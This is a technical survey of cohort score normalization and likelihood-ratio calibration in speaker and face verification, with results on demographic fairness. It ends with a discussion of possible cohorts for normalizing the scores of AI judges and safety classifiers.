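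In theory, a cohort is useless if the raw score is already the correct log-likelihood ratio for the two hypotheses, because that ratio captures all the information in the samples about who is speaking. Normalization can help only when the score falls short of this ideal because the model fits poorly, had too little training data, uses approximations, or is used on languages and recording equipment that its training data lacked. The history of the field fits this account. Matějka and colleagues note that the best systems in the US government's 2010 and 2012 speaker recognition evaluations did not normalize scores. Those evaluations used English speech over familiar kinds of telephone line, and there was plenty of matching training data. The 2016 evaluation switched to Tagalog and Cantonese, and normalization became important.

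### The cohort must contain only impostors

The argument fails if some cohort samples come from the person in the trial. Suppose a customer's call gets a raw score of 0.60, and the cohort has 100 recordings of other people, with scores that average 0.30 and have a standard deviation of 0.10. The customer's normalized score is 3.0. If five of the 100 recordings are instead of the customer and score around 0.80, the mean rises only to 0.325, but the standard deviation rises to 0.148. The normalized score falls to 1.9, so a system with a threshold of 2 would wrongly reject the customer.

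AS-norm makes this worse because it selects the highest-scoring recordings, which include the ones that do not belong in the cohort. With K = 10, half of the selected recordings would be the customer's own.

Matějka and colleagues suggest two precautions for cohorts without speaker labels. The first is to group the recordings by voice automatically and keep one from each group. The second is to discard cohort scores more than four or five standard deviations from the mean. The second would fail in the example above, because the five stray recordings inflate the standard deviation so much that they lie only 3.2 standard deviations from the mean. A single stray recording would lie 4.4 standard deviations away, so a limit of four would exclude it but a limit of five would not.

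### When normalization changes the ranking

Every formula above subtracts something from the raw score and divides by something. For S-norm, this can be written as

S-norm score = A·s(e, t) − B, with A = ½(1/σ_e + 1/σ_t) and B = ½(μ_e/σ_e + μ_t/σ_t).

If A and B were the same in every trial, normalization would be a single increasing function of the raw score and would only move the threshold. In the two-trial example, A is 10 in both trials, but B is 3.5 in caller A's trial and 4.75 in caller B's. Caller B would therefore need a raw score of 0.725 to match caller A's 0.60. With a raw score of 0.70, caller B would rank above caller A before normalization and below caller A after it.

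Z-norm cannot reorder calls to the same customer's account, because they all share the same μ_e and σ_e. It can only reorder calls to different accounts. Similarly, T-norm cannot change which enrolled person a recording resembles most, because every comparison with that recording uses the same μ_t and σ_t. S-norm can change either ranking, because each trial combines statistics from the enrolled person and the recording.

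The choice of cohort also matters. *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026) studies a system that labels each stretch of speech with one of several enrolled speakers. With an external cohort, the cohort statistics varied so little between enrolled speakers that normalization did not change their ranking. Using the enrolled speakers themselves as the cohort changed the ranking, but for the wrong reason. Enrolled speakers form clusters, and someone who sounds like several others in the group gets a high cohort mean and is penalized simply for that resemblance.

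The reordering changes the curve that plots missed customers against accepted impostors as the threshold varies. Moving the threshold only changes the system's position on that curve. *The awe and mystery of t-norm* (Navratil and Ramaswamy, 2003) starts from the common observation that T-norm tilts the curve, which it can do only by changing the ranking, and derives conditions for a tilt in either direction. When the curves with and without normalization cross, normalization helps a bank that tolerates very few impostors and harms a service that tolerates many, or the reverse.

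A developer can normalize scores and still guarantee a limit on false acceptances. *Identities, Not Pairs* (2026) proves this for a method that sets its threshold from the normalized scores of known impostors. The same limit holds for any symmetric cohort formula, though the choice of formula affects which trials the system accepts. The proof assumes that the people in the calibration data and in the new trials are exchangeable, meaning roughly that swapping them wouldn't change the statistics. A new language or a new kind of customer can violate that assumption.

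### Why a normalized score is not a likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio (LR) compares how probable the evidence is under two hypotheses, here that two face images show the same person or that they show different people. According to *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026), if a comparison score is given an LR of 1,000, a court should be able to expect scores like it to occur 1,000 times as often when the images show the same person as when they show different people.

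By contrast, a Z-norm score of 2.5 means that the trial scored 2.5 standard deviations above the average impostor. About 0.6% of impostors would score higher if their scores follow a normal distribution. The Z-norm score doesn't show how often real customers score near 2.5, because the mean and standard deviation come only from impostor scores.

*A Unified Framework for Score Normalization Techniques* (Mariéthoz and Bengio, 2005) derives Z-norm and T-norm from a ratio of two normal distributions, one for the customer's scores and one for impostors' scores. To reach the standard formulas, the derivation has to give both distributions the same standard deviation and set the customer's mean equal to the score from the current trial. The formulas therefore compare each claimant with a hypothetical customer whose average score equals the claimant's own, and leave out how the real customer usually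 scores.

Normalization can even spoil scores that were correct. *Impostor Score Statistics as Quality Measures for the Calibration of Speaker Verification* (Cumani and Sarni, 2022) starts with perfectly calibrated log-likelihood ratios that are normally distributed. A customer's target scores then have mean v/2 and the impostor scores have mean −v/2, both with variance v. A customer with a long, clear enrolled recording has a large v and is easy to tell from impostors. Z-norm shifts and scales each customer's scores so that the impostor scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which gives the target scores a mean of √v.

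Suppose one customer has v = 9 and another has v = 36. A Z-norm score of 2.5 corresponds to an original score of √v × 2.5 − v/2. For the first customer this is 7.5 − 4.5 = 3, a likelihood ratio of about 20 in favour of the same person. For the second it is 15 − 18 = −3, a likelihood ratio of about 20 against. The second customer's own recordings normally score around 6 after normalization, so 2.5 is suspiciously low. Z-norm gives both cases the same score, although the original scores separated them correctly. In Cumani and Sarni's simulation with three speakers, the unnormalized scores led to lower costs at every base rate they considered. They conclude that normalization comes close to optimal only if all customers are about equally easy to tell from impostors.

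Getting from a normalized score to a likelihood ratio takes a further step, calibration. The usual method is logistic regression, which fits

log LR = a × score + b

to trials whose correct answers are known. Those trials must include target trials, so somebody has to find people with at least two recordings each. A cohort needs only one recording per person. Cumani and Sarni propose doing both jobs at once. On the enrolled side, their formula is

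log LR = α·s + β·(cohort mean) + γ·(cohort variance) + k,

with all four constants fitted to labelled trials. If the cohort statistics are uninformative, the fit can set β and γ near zero, whereas Z-norm subtracts the cohort mean regardless.

If a likelihood ratio (LR) is calibrated, the threshold can be calculated from the proportion of genuine callers and how bad each kind of error is. If 1% of callers are genuine and both kinds of error are equally bad, the system should accept a claim when the LR exceeds 99. If half are genuine, it should accept when the LR exceeds 1.

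### Measuring calibration with Cllr

Neither the equal error rate nor AUROC can tell whether likelihood ratios are right, since both depend only on ranking. Brümmer and du Preez proposed a measure for this purpose in 2006, the cost of log-likelihood ratio, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over target trials + average of log₂(1 + LR) over impostor trials].

A perfect system would have a Cllr of 0. A system that always outputs an LR of 1, and so provides no evidence, has a Cllr of 1. Cllr penalizes confident errors heavily. A target trial with an LR of 100 adds 0.014 to the first average's sum, while one with an LR of 1/100 adds 6.7. A system that is often confidently wrong can therefore have a Cllr above 1, which is worse than having no system. Researchers often also report the minimum Cllr, the lowest value that any order-preserving rescaling of the scores could achieve. The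 difference between the actual and minimum Cllr is the loss due to poor calibration.

A system can rank trials very well and still have a poor Cllr. *The DKU System for the Speaker Recognition Task of the 2019 VOiCES* (Cai, Qin and colleagues, 2019) describes a speaker verification system that scored with plain cosines. On the development data, its equal error rate was 2.4% and its Cllr was 0.81. The Cllr was poor because it treats each score as a log-likelihood ratio, and a cosine cannot exceed 1, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 2.7. Even if every target trial scored 1 and every impostor trial scored 0, the Cllr would be 0.73. After the researchers combined several systems and calibrated the result, the Cllr fell to 0.08, while the equal error rate fell only to 1.9%.

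### Faces, demographic groups and neighbours

All of these formulas work unchanged for face embeddings. Face researchers have paid particular attention to demographic groups, because many systems give two strangers from one group higher scores than two strangers from another. With a single threshold, the first group then has more false acceptances.

An ordinary Z-norm cohort mixes all demographic groups, so many of its scores compare people who are easy to tell apart. *Score Normalization for Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition* (Linghu, de Freitas Pereira and colleagues, 2024) restricts the cohort to the demographic group of the person in the sample. This leaves fewer scores per person for estimating a mean and standard deviation, so the paper also proposes comparing cohort members with each other within each group and using one mean and standard deviation for the whole group. A developer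 can compute these in advance from many pairs, but the system then needs to know each enrolled person's group.

Aligning the groups' impostor scores can misalign their target scores. Suppose impostor scores average 0.00 in one group and 0.10 in another, target scores average 0.60 in both, and every standard deviation is 0.10. Normalizing by group brings both impostor averages to 0, but the target averages become 6 in the first group and 5 in the second. At a threshold of 3.1, both groups have a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, but the system wrongly rejects 0.2% of genuine users in the first group and 2.9% in the second. A single threshold on the raw scores would have rejected equal shares. Linghu and colleagues address this by also using known target pairs from each group. One of their methods fits a separate logistic regression for each group. Another takes the share of the group's target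 scores that lie below the trial's score, adds the corresponding share of its impostor scores, and subtracts 1. Both methods require target pairs, so they lose the main convenience of a cohort, which needs only impostors.

Other methods avoid demographic labels by using neighbours in embedding space. Geradts applies T-norm with the 100 highest scores from a cohort of 600 faces of mixed origin, which narrows the differences between groups without removing them. *Identities, Not Pairs* includes a formula originally devised for matching words between languages, where some words' embeddings are close to nearly everything. The formula doubles the raw score and subtracts each side's average score against its ten nearest cohort members, without dividing by a standard deviation. In *Post-Comparison Mitigation of Demographic Bias in Face Recognition Using Fair Score Normalization*, Terhörst and colleagues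 (2020) sort face embeddings into clusters, find a suitable threshold for each cluster, and adjust scores using the cluster thresholds and a global one. The clusters replace demographic labels, but finding the thresholds requires pairs of images known to show the same person.

Calibration can also fail for particular groups without the overall Cllr showing it. Geradts tested face recognition systems on computer-generated faces in simulated surveillance footage, using one calibration for all groups. Averaged over seven systems, the likelihood ratios were about twice too high for Indonesian faces and 2.6 times too low for Northern European faces, relative to the average group. The errors ran in the same general direction on real photographs, but their size depended on the image collection. Calibrating each group separately did not improve the overall Cllr. A laboratory that monitored only the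 overall Cllr would therefore not have seen that the same reported likelihood ratio was stronger evidence against a Northern European suspect than against an Indonesian one.

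## Where has cohort normalization helped or hurt in speaker and face verification?

In speaker verification, cohort normalization has cut error rates by up to about 40% when the cohort resembled the test recordings, but has often raised them when the cohort did not. It has done little for systems whose training data already covered the new conditions. In face verification, it has narrowed some gaps between demographic groups, but the results vary between networks and image collections, and errors have increased for some groups.

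Most of the speaker results are equal error rates (EERs) or minimum detection costs. A detection cost is a weighted sum of the share of genuine callers that the system rejects and the share of impostors that it accepts. The weights usually assume that genuine callers are rare, so accepting impostors counts more heavily. Researchers choose the threshold for both measures using the test set's own labels, so a low value does not mean that a threshold set on other data would work.

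### Cohorts that match the test recordings

Thienpondt, Desplanques and Demuynck (2020), in *Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification with Domain-Balanced Hard Prototype Mining*, used AS-norm with the 40 nearest cohort members and changed the cohort while keeping everything else fixed. Their system won one task of a 2020 competition on short recordings, in which every customer enrolled in Farsi and the caller then spoke Farsi or English. Only 588 of the 9,077 speakers in the training data came from the competition's Farsi recordings, and most of the others came from VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrities' speech from YouTube.

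| Cohort | EER | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|
| No normalization | 2.14% | 0.095 |
| VoxCeleb | 2.46% | 0.130 |
| Farsi | 1.69% | 0.076 |
| VoxCeleb and Farsi | 1.72% | 0.076 |

The Farsi cohort lowered the minimum detection cost by 20%, while the VoxCeleb cohort raised it by 38%. Combining the two worked almost as well as using Farsi alone, presumably because AS-norm selected mostly Farsi speakers on its own. A developer who is unsure which recordings match can therefore include several kinds, as long as one of them matches.

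Even the Farsi cohort is a poor match when the customer's sample is in Farsi but the call is in English. Farsi-speaking impostors score higher against a Farsi sample than English-speaking impostors do, so the cohort mean is too high for judging an English call. Thienpondt and colleagues detect English calls automatically and lower the mean by an estimate of this difference. This reduced the EER further, from 1.69% to 1.63%.

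Han, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The SJTU System for Short-duration Speaker Verification Challenge 2021*, handled the same problem by drawing the customer's cohort from people who speak the caller's language. The EER fell for all four of their networks, in one case from 2.32% to 1.98%, and the minimum cost fell by 7% to 16%. They compared this method only with unnormalized scores, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from matching the language and how much ordinary AS-norm would have achieved.

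The gains are largest when the test recordings are very different from the system's training data. Cumani and Sarni (2023), in *From adaptive score normalization to adaptive data normalization for speaker verification systems*, trained two classifiers on older collections and tested them on recordings from the speaker recognition evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One classifier, PLDA, is a probabilistic model of how embeddings vary within and between speakers, and the other learns directly from pairs of recordings. The cohorts were 2,000 to 2,500 recordings from the same evaluations as the test recordings, without speaker labels. The table gives EERs. Its last column, AD-norm, is the paper's own method, which corrects embeddings instead of scores.

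| Test set | Training data | Classifier | No normalization | AS-norm | AD-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST 2016 | Older | PLDA | 11.3% | 8.7% | 7.6% |
| NIST 2016 | Older | Pairwise | 12.2% | 7.3% | 6.6% |
| NIST 2019 | Older | PLDA | 9.7% | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| NIST 2019 | Older | Pairwise | 7.1% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| NIST 2019 | Older and 2018 | PLDA | 6.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| NIST 2019 | Older and 2018 | Pairwise | 3.6% | 3.9% | 4.1% |

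The 2018 data partly match the 2019 test. Adding them to the pairwise classifier's training halved its EER, a larger gain than either normalization had achieved. Normalizing scores after this training made the EER slightly worse. Unlabelled recordings from the new domain thus helped a lot when the classifier had not been trained on that domain, but training on some labelled recordings helped more, at least for this classifier.

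When training data, cohort and test all come from similar sources, AS-norm has little to correct. Li and Lee trained two networks on one part of VoxCeleb, drew the cohort from that part, and tested on another part. On the hardest list of trials, AS-norm lowered the EER from 1.98% to 1.81% for one network and from 1.66% to 1.62% for the other. On an easier list the EERs also fell, but the minimum costs rose from 0.100 to 0.111 and from 0.070 to 0.079. For the second network, a further calibration step using labelled trials, recording lengths and cohort means lowered the EER on the hardest list from 1.62% to 1.49%, a larger drop than AS-norm had given.

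### Correcting the embeddings

AD-norm finds the cohort members most similar to a recording and subtracts their average embedding from the recording's embedding. It then rescales the result to standard length and scores it with the unchanged classifier. If a new language or telephone line shifts all embeddings in roughly the same direction, the subtraction removes that shift before scoring.

Cumani and Sarni show why AS-norm achieves something similar but less complete. Take the simplest case, in which the score is the dot product e·t of the two embeddings. Write m_e for the average embedding of the cohort members near the enrolled sample and m_t for the average near the test sample. AD-norm computes

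(e − m_e)·(t − m_t) = e·t − e·m_t − m_e·t + m_e·m_t.

Now take the variant of AS-norm that scores each sample against the other sample's neighbours, and leave out the division by standard deviations. The enrolled sample's mean score against the caller's neighbours is e·m_t, and the caller's mean score against the customer's neighbours is m_e·t. Averaging the two corrected scores gives

e·t − ½ e·m_t − ½ m_e·t.

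AS-norm therefore makes only half of each correction that involves the trial's own samples. This explains AD-norm's advantage only if scores differ between domains by a shift. If speakers' scores are also more spread out in one language, they need to be rescaled, which AS-norm does and AD-norm does not. In most of the comparisons, averaging the two methods' scores worked as well as the better method, or nearly as well.

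AD-norm also takes less computation than AS-norm, because a system can correct each recording once, when it computes the embedding, while AS-norm needs extra calculations for each pair of recordings. But AD-norm still depends on a suitable cohort.

### When no matching cohort exists

NIST's 2024 evaluation used audio from phone calls and videos in Arabic, English and French, so the customer's sample might come from a phone call in one language and the test sample from a video in another. In *Analysis of the ABC classification backends for NIST SRE24*, Cumani, Silnova and colleagues (2025) report minimum costs for two scoring methods, each tested with a fixed set of training data and again with additional data and a different network.

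| Scoring | Training data | No normalization | AS-norm | AD-norm | Calibration by source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Fixed | 0.647 | 0.788 | 0.648 | 0.614 |
| Pairwise classifier | Fixed | 0.606 | 0.720 | 0.616 | 0.572 |
| Cosine | Additional | 0.500 | 0.669 | 0.507 | 0.488 |
| Pairwise classifier | Additional | 0.430 | 0.521 | 0.440 | 0.397 |

AS-norm made all four systems clearly worse, even though the researchers gave it an advantage by choosing the cohort size that worked best on the evaluation data. AD-norm did much less damage but never helped.

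The researchers partly blame the lack of a suitable cohort. NIST's development recordings matched the evaluation but came from only 20 speakers, and AS-norm usually keeps several dozen to several hundred cohort members per sample. The researchers therefore drew the cohort from NIST's 2021 evaluation, which involved different languages. AS-norm uses the nearest cohort members even when none of them closely resembles the recording. A recording unlike the whole cohort then gets a low mean cohort score, which suggests that impostors would match it poorly, although impostors who share its language and source might match it well.

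Calibration by source fits a separate slope and offset for each combination of sources, such as an enrolled sample from a phone call and a test sample from a video. It lowered the minimum cost of all four systems by 2% to 8%. Like AS-norm, it used recordings from the 2021 evaluation, so fresher or better-matched data cannot explain its advantage. Unlike AS-norm, it also needed labels showing which pairs came from the same speaker and whether each recording was a phone call or a video.

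Even with those labels, Cumani and colleagues needed a final calibration on labelled trials from the 20 development speakers before they could use the scores with a preset threshold, because the languages had changed since 2021.

Few studies directly test whether normalized scores keep their meaning in a new setting. In *A Speaker Verification Backend with Robust Performance across Conditions*, Ferrer, McLaren and Brümmer (2021) calibrated scores on one group of datasets and measured Cllr on others. Cllr penalizes wrong likelihood ratios even if their order is right. They used a PLDA system and took 1,000 cohort recordings from each domain in the training data. S-norm and AS-norm improved both ranking and calibration on test data similar to the training data, but calibration failed with both methods in unfamiliar conditions.

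The choice of cohort size showed the same problem. On familiar data, AS-norm worked best with the nearest 900 cohort members. When two less familiar datasets were included, the best setting was 6,000, which amounts to plain S-norm. A developer who tuned the method on familiar data would have picked a setting less suited to the unfamiliar data, with no warning that calibration would fail.

### Calibration that adapts to the recording

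Ferrer and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no cohort when it runs. Their system computes the calibration slope and offset separately for each trial, using the lengths of the two recordings and six numbers derived from each embedding. It trains on many varied datasets that are labeled by speaker but don't need labels for recording conditions. Compared with a standard PLDA system, it lowered Cllr by up to 85%. Some calibration error remained, but Cllr stayed below 1 on every test set, whereas the standard system's Cllr sometimes exceeded 1, which is worse than having no system.

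Adaptive calibration worked reliably only when Ferrer and colleagues trained it together with the scoring. Adding it to a finished PLDA system brought no consistent gain over a single calibration. The calibration by source in the 2024 evaluation was also added to a finished system and did help, but it had an easier task, with two known sources and labelled trials for each combination. Ferrer and colleagues also found that the version of their system that did best on familiar data did extremely badly on other data, so they had to choose the final version using datasets that differed from the training data.

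Information about language can play the same role as information about the source. *AMECxSV* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2026) studied a collection with 39 languages and added two inputs to the calibration step for each trial, whether both recordings are in the same language and how long they are. The EER fell from 3.15% to 2.42% for one existing system and from 0.64% to 0.43% for another. In a separate test that combined six systems, the extra information lowered the EER from 2.15% to 1.85%, and shuffling it between trials removed the gain.

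Simpler versions did less well. When Wei and colleagues calibrated a single system and added only whether the languages matched, the EER hardly changed (3.60% to 3.52%), and the detection cost rose from 0.42 to 0.55 at a threshold set in advance for cases where 1% of callers are genuine. The full method was also trained on an unusually large set of 5.4 million labelled trials from 485 speakers. The test speakers were new but came from the same collection, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform in a language for which a developer has no labels.

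### When the enrolled speakers are the cohort

A developer without an outside cohort might use the enrolled people instead, since their recordings come from the system's own microphones and rooms. *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* tested this in its speaker-tagging system, which labels each stretch of speech with an enrolled person's name or rejects it as an outsider's. The table shows the percentage of enrolled people's speech segments that the system accepted under the right name, at thresholds that accepted 1% of outsiders' segments. One benchmark uses recordings of real Korean meetings, with 53 enrolled speakers, and the other uses conversations that researchers assembled from audiobooks, with 150 enrolled speakers.

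| Normalization | Meetings, outside cohort | Meetings, enrolled cohort | Audiobooks, outside cohort | Audiobooks, enrolled cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 81.6 | 87.9 | 87.9 |
| Z-norm | 85.3 | 41.7 | 81.3 | 82.2 |
| T-norm | 85.4 | 47.8 | 80.3 | 80.7 |
| S-norm | 85.4 | 46.3 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
| AS-norm | 82.8 | 77.4 | 83.2 | 80.8 |

With the outside cohort, which came from an online video collection, every method helped on the meetings and hurt on the audiobooks. The researchers explain that the audiobook recordings are so uniform that there is little to correct, and that the cohort sounds quite different from them. In that case, normalization only adds estimation error. AS-norm did the least harm on the audiobooks but also helped the least on the meetings, even though the researchers tried several cohort sizes and reported the best result.

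When the cohort was the other enrolled people, Z-norm, T-norm and S-norm lost nearly half of the correct detections on the meetings. This happened because several colleagues often enrol from the same meeting, so their samples share a room and a microphone, and embeddings pick up both. A person's mean score against the cohort then depends mainly on how many of its members enrolled from the same meeting as that person.

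Suppose Anna enrolled from a meeting with many colleagues, and Ben enrolled alone. Anna's sample scores 0.40 on average against the other enrolled people, and Ben's scores 0.10. At a later meeting in a different room, each of them scores 0.60 against their own sample. Subtracting each person's mean leaves Anna with 0.20 and Ben with 0.50. An outsider who scores 0.45 against Ben's sample is left with 0.35, so any threshold that accepts Anna also accepts the outsider as Ben. Without normalization, a threshold of 0.50 would accept Anna and Ben and reject the outsider. The researchers saw this pattern in their data. People with the highest cohort means had most of their segments rejected, and false alarms were concentrated among those with the lowest. The audiobooks have no such clusters of people enrolled from the same meeting, and there the enrolled cohort did about as well as the outside one.

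The paper's own method uses the enrolled people differently, by scoring each segment against everyone enrolled except the candidate. It lowers the candidate's score if many of those other scores are high, or if their pattern differs from the one the candidate's own sample produced at enrolment. It ignores any constant shift or change of scale between the two patterns, so a shared microphone does not lower anyone's score. Without an outside cohort, the method raised detection from 87.9% to 91.1% on the audiobooks and from 81.6% to 85.3% on the meetings. With only ten enrolled speakers, however, it was slightly harmful on average.

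### Error rates by demographic group in face verification

*Post-Comparison Mitigation of Demographic Bias in Face Recognition Using Fair Score Normalization* adjusts scores using the thresholds of face clusters. It tested two networks on three collections of photographs. On one collection, at a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, the network FaceNet wrongly rejected 31.8% of genuine pairs for Asian faces, 24.9% for Black faces and 10.9% for White faces. Normalization changed these rates to 25.5%, 23.6% and 12.8%, so the gap narrowed partly because the error rate for White faces rose. With the second network, VGGFace, the rate for Black faces fell from 41.2% to 37.4%, but the rates for Asian and White faces rose slightly.

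Later tests of this cluster method were less favourable. Linghu and colleagues compared it with their own methods in 28 combinations of network and test. They measured unfairness as the ratio of the worst-off group's error rate to a typical group's, counting both false acceptances and false rejections. The cluster method reduced unfairness in only 9 of the 28 combinations. Z-norm with a cohort from the enrolled person's own demographic group reduced it in 27 and changed overall accuracy little in most cases.

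Group labels affected the results in one test with four ethnic groups. Ordinary Z-norm with a mixed cohort reduced unfairness from 3.8 to 1.6 for the weakest of five networks, made almost no difference to three others, and raised unfairness from 2.4 to 3.1 for the fifth. Drawing the cohort from the person's own group lowered the fifth network's unfairness to 1.7, although it made one of the other four slightly worse. Even where the combined measure improved, Linghu and colleagues found that differences in false acceptances shrank while differences in false rejections grew, which can happen when a method aligns only the impostor scores.

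*FairCal* (2021), by Salvador and colleagues, also sorts faces into clusters, but uses labelled pairs to fit a separate calibration in each cluster. With one older network, the share of genuine pairs accepted at a false acceptance rate of 0.1% rose from 19.5% to 44.3%. The earlier cluster method reached 44.7%, but a separate calibration for each true demographic group reached only 24.1%. Clusters may do better than demographic labels because they also capture differences in pose or image quality.

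Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, repeated the comparison with more recent networks. They also proposed a calibration that uses both the similarity score and the pair's position in embedding space, without clusters or group labels. The table shows the percentage of genuine pairs that one network accepted at a false acceptance rate of 0.1% on three benchmarks.

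| Method | Group labels needed? | RFW | BFW | LFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 61.7 | 87.8 | 62.9 |
| Cluster thresholds | No | 58.7 | 87.7 | 51.6 |
| Cluster calibration (*FairCal*) | No | 65.9 | 87.9 | 66.9 |
| Z-norm within the person's group | Yes | 62.6 | 87.8 | 61.4 |
| Calibration within true groups | Yes | 63.8 | 87.8 | 60.9 |
| Calibration by position and local density | No | 64.9 | 87.9 | 62.5 |

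These overall figures measure each method's effect on accuracy, not whether it treats groups alike. The large gains seen with older networks have mostly disappeared. On BFW, the largest of the three benchmarks, no method in the table changes the result by more than 0.1 points. Cluster thresholds lowered accuracy in seven of nine combinations of network and benchmark. Brown and Russell set those thresholds for a false acceptance rate of 5% but measured accuracy at a rate of 0.1%. This may have put the method at a disadvantage, since its inventors had used 0.1% for both.

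More flexible calibration can also make verification much worse when there is little data. One version of Brown and Russell's method uses a small neural network with about 527,000 parameters. On LFW, which has only 6,000 pairs, this version cut the share of genuine pairs accepted from 88.7% to 47.0% for one face network. It did worse than no calibration in all nine combinations.

T-norm with a mixed cohort is the easiest option to set up, because it needs neither group labels nor paired samples from the same person. Geradts used 600 computer-generated faces as the cohort and tested on images of real faces degraded to security-camera quality. Without normalization, the highest false acceptance rate of any group was 3.2 to 3.9 times the lowest, depending on the system. T-norm with the whole cohort reduced this ratio to between 1.8 and 2.8, and using only the 100 highest cohort scores reduced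 it to between 1.8 and 2.3. On another collection, using only the 100 highest scores slightly widened the gap between women and men.

Geradts also tested whether a calibration learned from computer-generated images would transfer to real ones, using a commercial system and surveillance images of 130 people. Its Cllr on the real images was 0.13. After T-norm with the whole cohort, Cllr was 0.020, almost as good as the 0.018 of a calibration fitted to the real images. With only the 100 highest cohort scores, 4% to 7% of pairs showing different people received likelihood ratios above 1, compared with 0.5% for the whole cohort. This made the evidence unsafe, even though this version had narrowed the gaps between groups the most. Geradts chose the whole cohort after comparing several combinations on these same 130 people, most of them from Croatia, so the successful transfer still needs confirmation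 with other cameras and populations.

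## What would serve as the cohort for an AI judge or a safety classifier?

In speaker verification, every member of the cohort is known to be an impostor. AI judges and safety classifiers have no equally obvious source of comparison items with known answers.

A judge usually scores a prompt and an answer together. If we treat the prompt as the enrolled sample and the answer as the test sample, scoring other answers to the same prompt resembles Z-norm, and scoring the same answer under other prompts resembles T-norm. A safety classifier often scores a single prompt or response, so it can't score that item against a cohort member. Its cohort can describe the item's language or domain, but not the item itself. Every item from the same context then gets the same correction, which amounts to setting a separate threshold for each context.

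| Cohort | Held fixed | Extra model calls | Class-pure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other answers to the same prompt | Prompt | Several new answers and judge calls per prompt | No |
| The same answer under other prompts | Answer | Several judge calls per answer | Nearly, for relevance; not for harm |
| Known-harmless items | Language or domain | One batch per context, repeated when the model changes | Yes, if the labels are right |
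| Recent unlabelled traffic | User population and period | None | No |

Nobody appears to have published a test of AS-norm on an AI judge or a text safety classifier. The most similar method is reference centering, which is for reward models.

### Four possible cohorts

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) uses two small language models to generate six or twelve reference answers to each prompt, then subtracts the references' mean score from the score of the answer under test. With twelve references per prompt, scoring answers to 1,000 prompts requires generating and scoring 12,000 extra answers, but all answers to the same prompt can share its references.

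The reference answers differ from impostors because some of them may be excellent. Their mean score also depends on which models wrote them. An answer that scores 3.1 has a centered score of 1.1 if weak models wrote the references and they average 2.0, but 0.3 if stronger models wrote them and they average 2.8. This would not affect comparisons between prompts if the stronger models raised the average equally for every prompt. But if the models write well about cooking and badly about mathematics, a mediocre mathematics answer gets a higher centered score than an equally mediocre recipe.

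An answer placed under the wrong prompt is a closer match for an impostor. A recipe for bread is almost certainly a poor answer to a question about tax law. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored answers under four randomly chosen other prompts, though only to study the reward models, not to normalize their scores. To see what normalization would do, write the score as

score = fit between prompt and answer + prompt offset + answer offset.

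The answer offset might be a bonus for length or polished style that the answer gets under any prompt. Subtracting the answer's mean score under other prompts removes this bonus, but it leaves the prompt's own offset in place and also subtracts the average offset of the other prompts. Training a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt leaves the prompt offset undetermined, so this cohort corrects the answer offset when the prompt offset is the one that needs correcting.

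One could instead take answers written for other prompts and score them as answers to this one. This keeps the prompt fixed, needs no new answers, and would remove the prompt offset if it were the same for irrelevant and relevant answers. But a judge may give nearly every irrelevant answer a 1 out of 10, whatever the prompt, and a cohort of identical 1s wouldn't show how harshly the judge treats serious answers. Swart and Brümmer found a milder form of this problem in speaker recognition, where hidden shifts affected impostor scores less than target scores.

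Neither kind of mismatched pair is class-pure for harm. Instructions for making a weapon are still harmful under a question about bread.

For a safety classifier, the nearest equivalent of a set of strangers' recordings is a set of harmless items from the same language or domain. A developer with ten languages and 500 harmless prompts in each would need 5,000 classifier calls, and could reuse the results until the classifier changed. The main difficulty is finding harmless prompts that resemble what users write in each language, since a curated set such as Dolly can give a misleading threshold.

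Recent traffic solves that problem and needs no extra scoring, because the monitor has already scored it. Where misuse is rare, nearly all of this traffic is also from one class, harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and harmful requests score 0.85 higher on average, they raise the mean score by less than 0.001. A judge of answer quality lacks this advantage, because its traffic contains answers of every quality.

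An equivalent of AS-norm would compare each request's score with the scores of the most similar harmless requests. A classifier that reads one item at a time cannot measure similarity, so a separate embedding model would have to select those requests. Suppose a harmful request scores 0.90 and a harmless question about killing mosquitoes scores 0.60. Their normalized scores are 8.5 and 5.5 against a broad harmless cohort with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.10, but 2.3 and 0.3 against a cohort of alarming but harmless questions with mean 0.55 and standard deviation 0.15. With the second cohort, a threshold of 2 would flag only the harmful request, but it would miss a more carefully worded harmful request with a raw score of 0.70, which normalizes to 1.0.

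A developer can also vary a judge's instructions, which have no counterpart in verification. In *PRISM*, Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026) keep the prompt and answer fixed and ask the judge to give some attribute more or less weight than usual. GPT-5.6 Sol rated one news summary 6 out of 10 under the usual instructions, 5 when told to give more weight to coverage of the article, and 7 when told to give it less. The differences between these scores cannot reveal a constant offset, because a judge that is 1.5 points too harsh under all three instructions would produce the same differences. They therefore use human ratings to learn how to turn the differences into a correction. In their main test on summaries, the method needed 38 calls to GPT-5.6 Sol per article instead of one.

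### What subtracting the mean removes

A simple model shows what any cohort from an item's own context can do:

score = a × q + b + noise.

Here q is the item's true quality or harm, a is the scale on which the judge expresses it, and b is the offset of the context. If the cohort's average true quality is q̄, its mean score is about a × q̄ + b. Subtracting this gives

normalized score = a × (q − q̄) + noise.

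The offset b has gone, but so has a × q̄, the cohort's real average quality. For one item from context 1 and another from context 2, the difference between their normalized scores is, apart from noise,

a × (q₁ − q₂) − a × (q̄₁ − q̄₂).

The comparison is right only if the two cohorts are equally good, or equally harmful, on average. Otherwise the method subtracts a real difference along with the offset. A larger cohort reduces sampling error but doesn't remove this difference. If reference scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the mean of 12 scores is typically off by 0.29 points and the mean of 1,200 by 0.03, but the difference between the cohorts' true averages, q̄₁ and q̄₂, stays the same.

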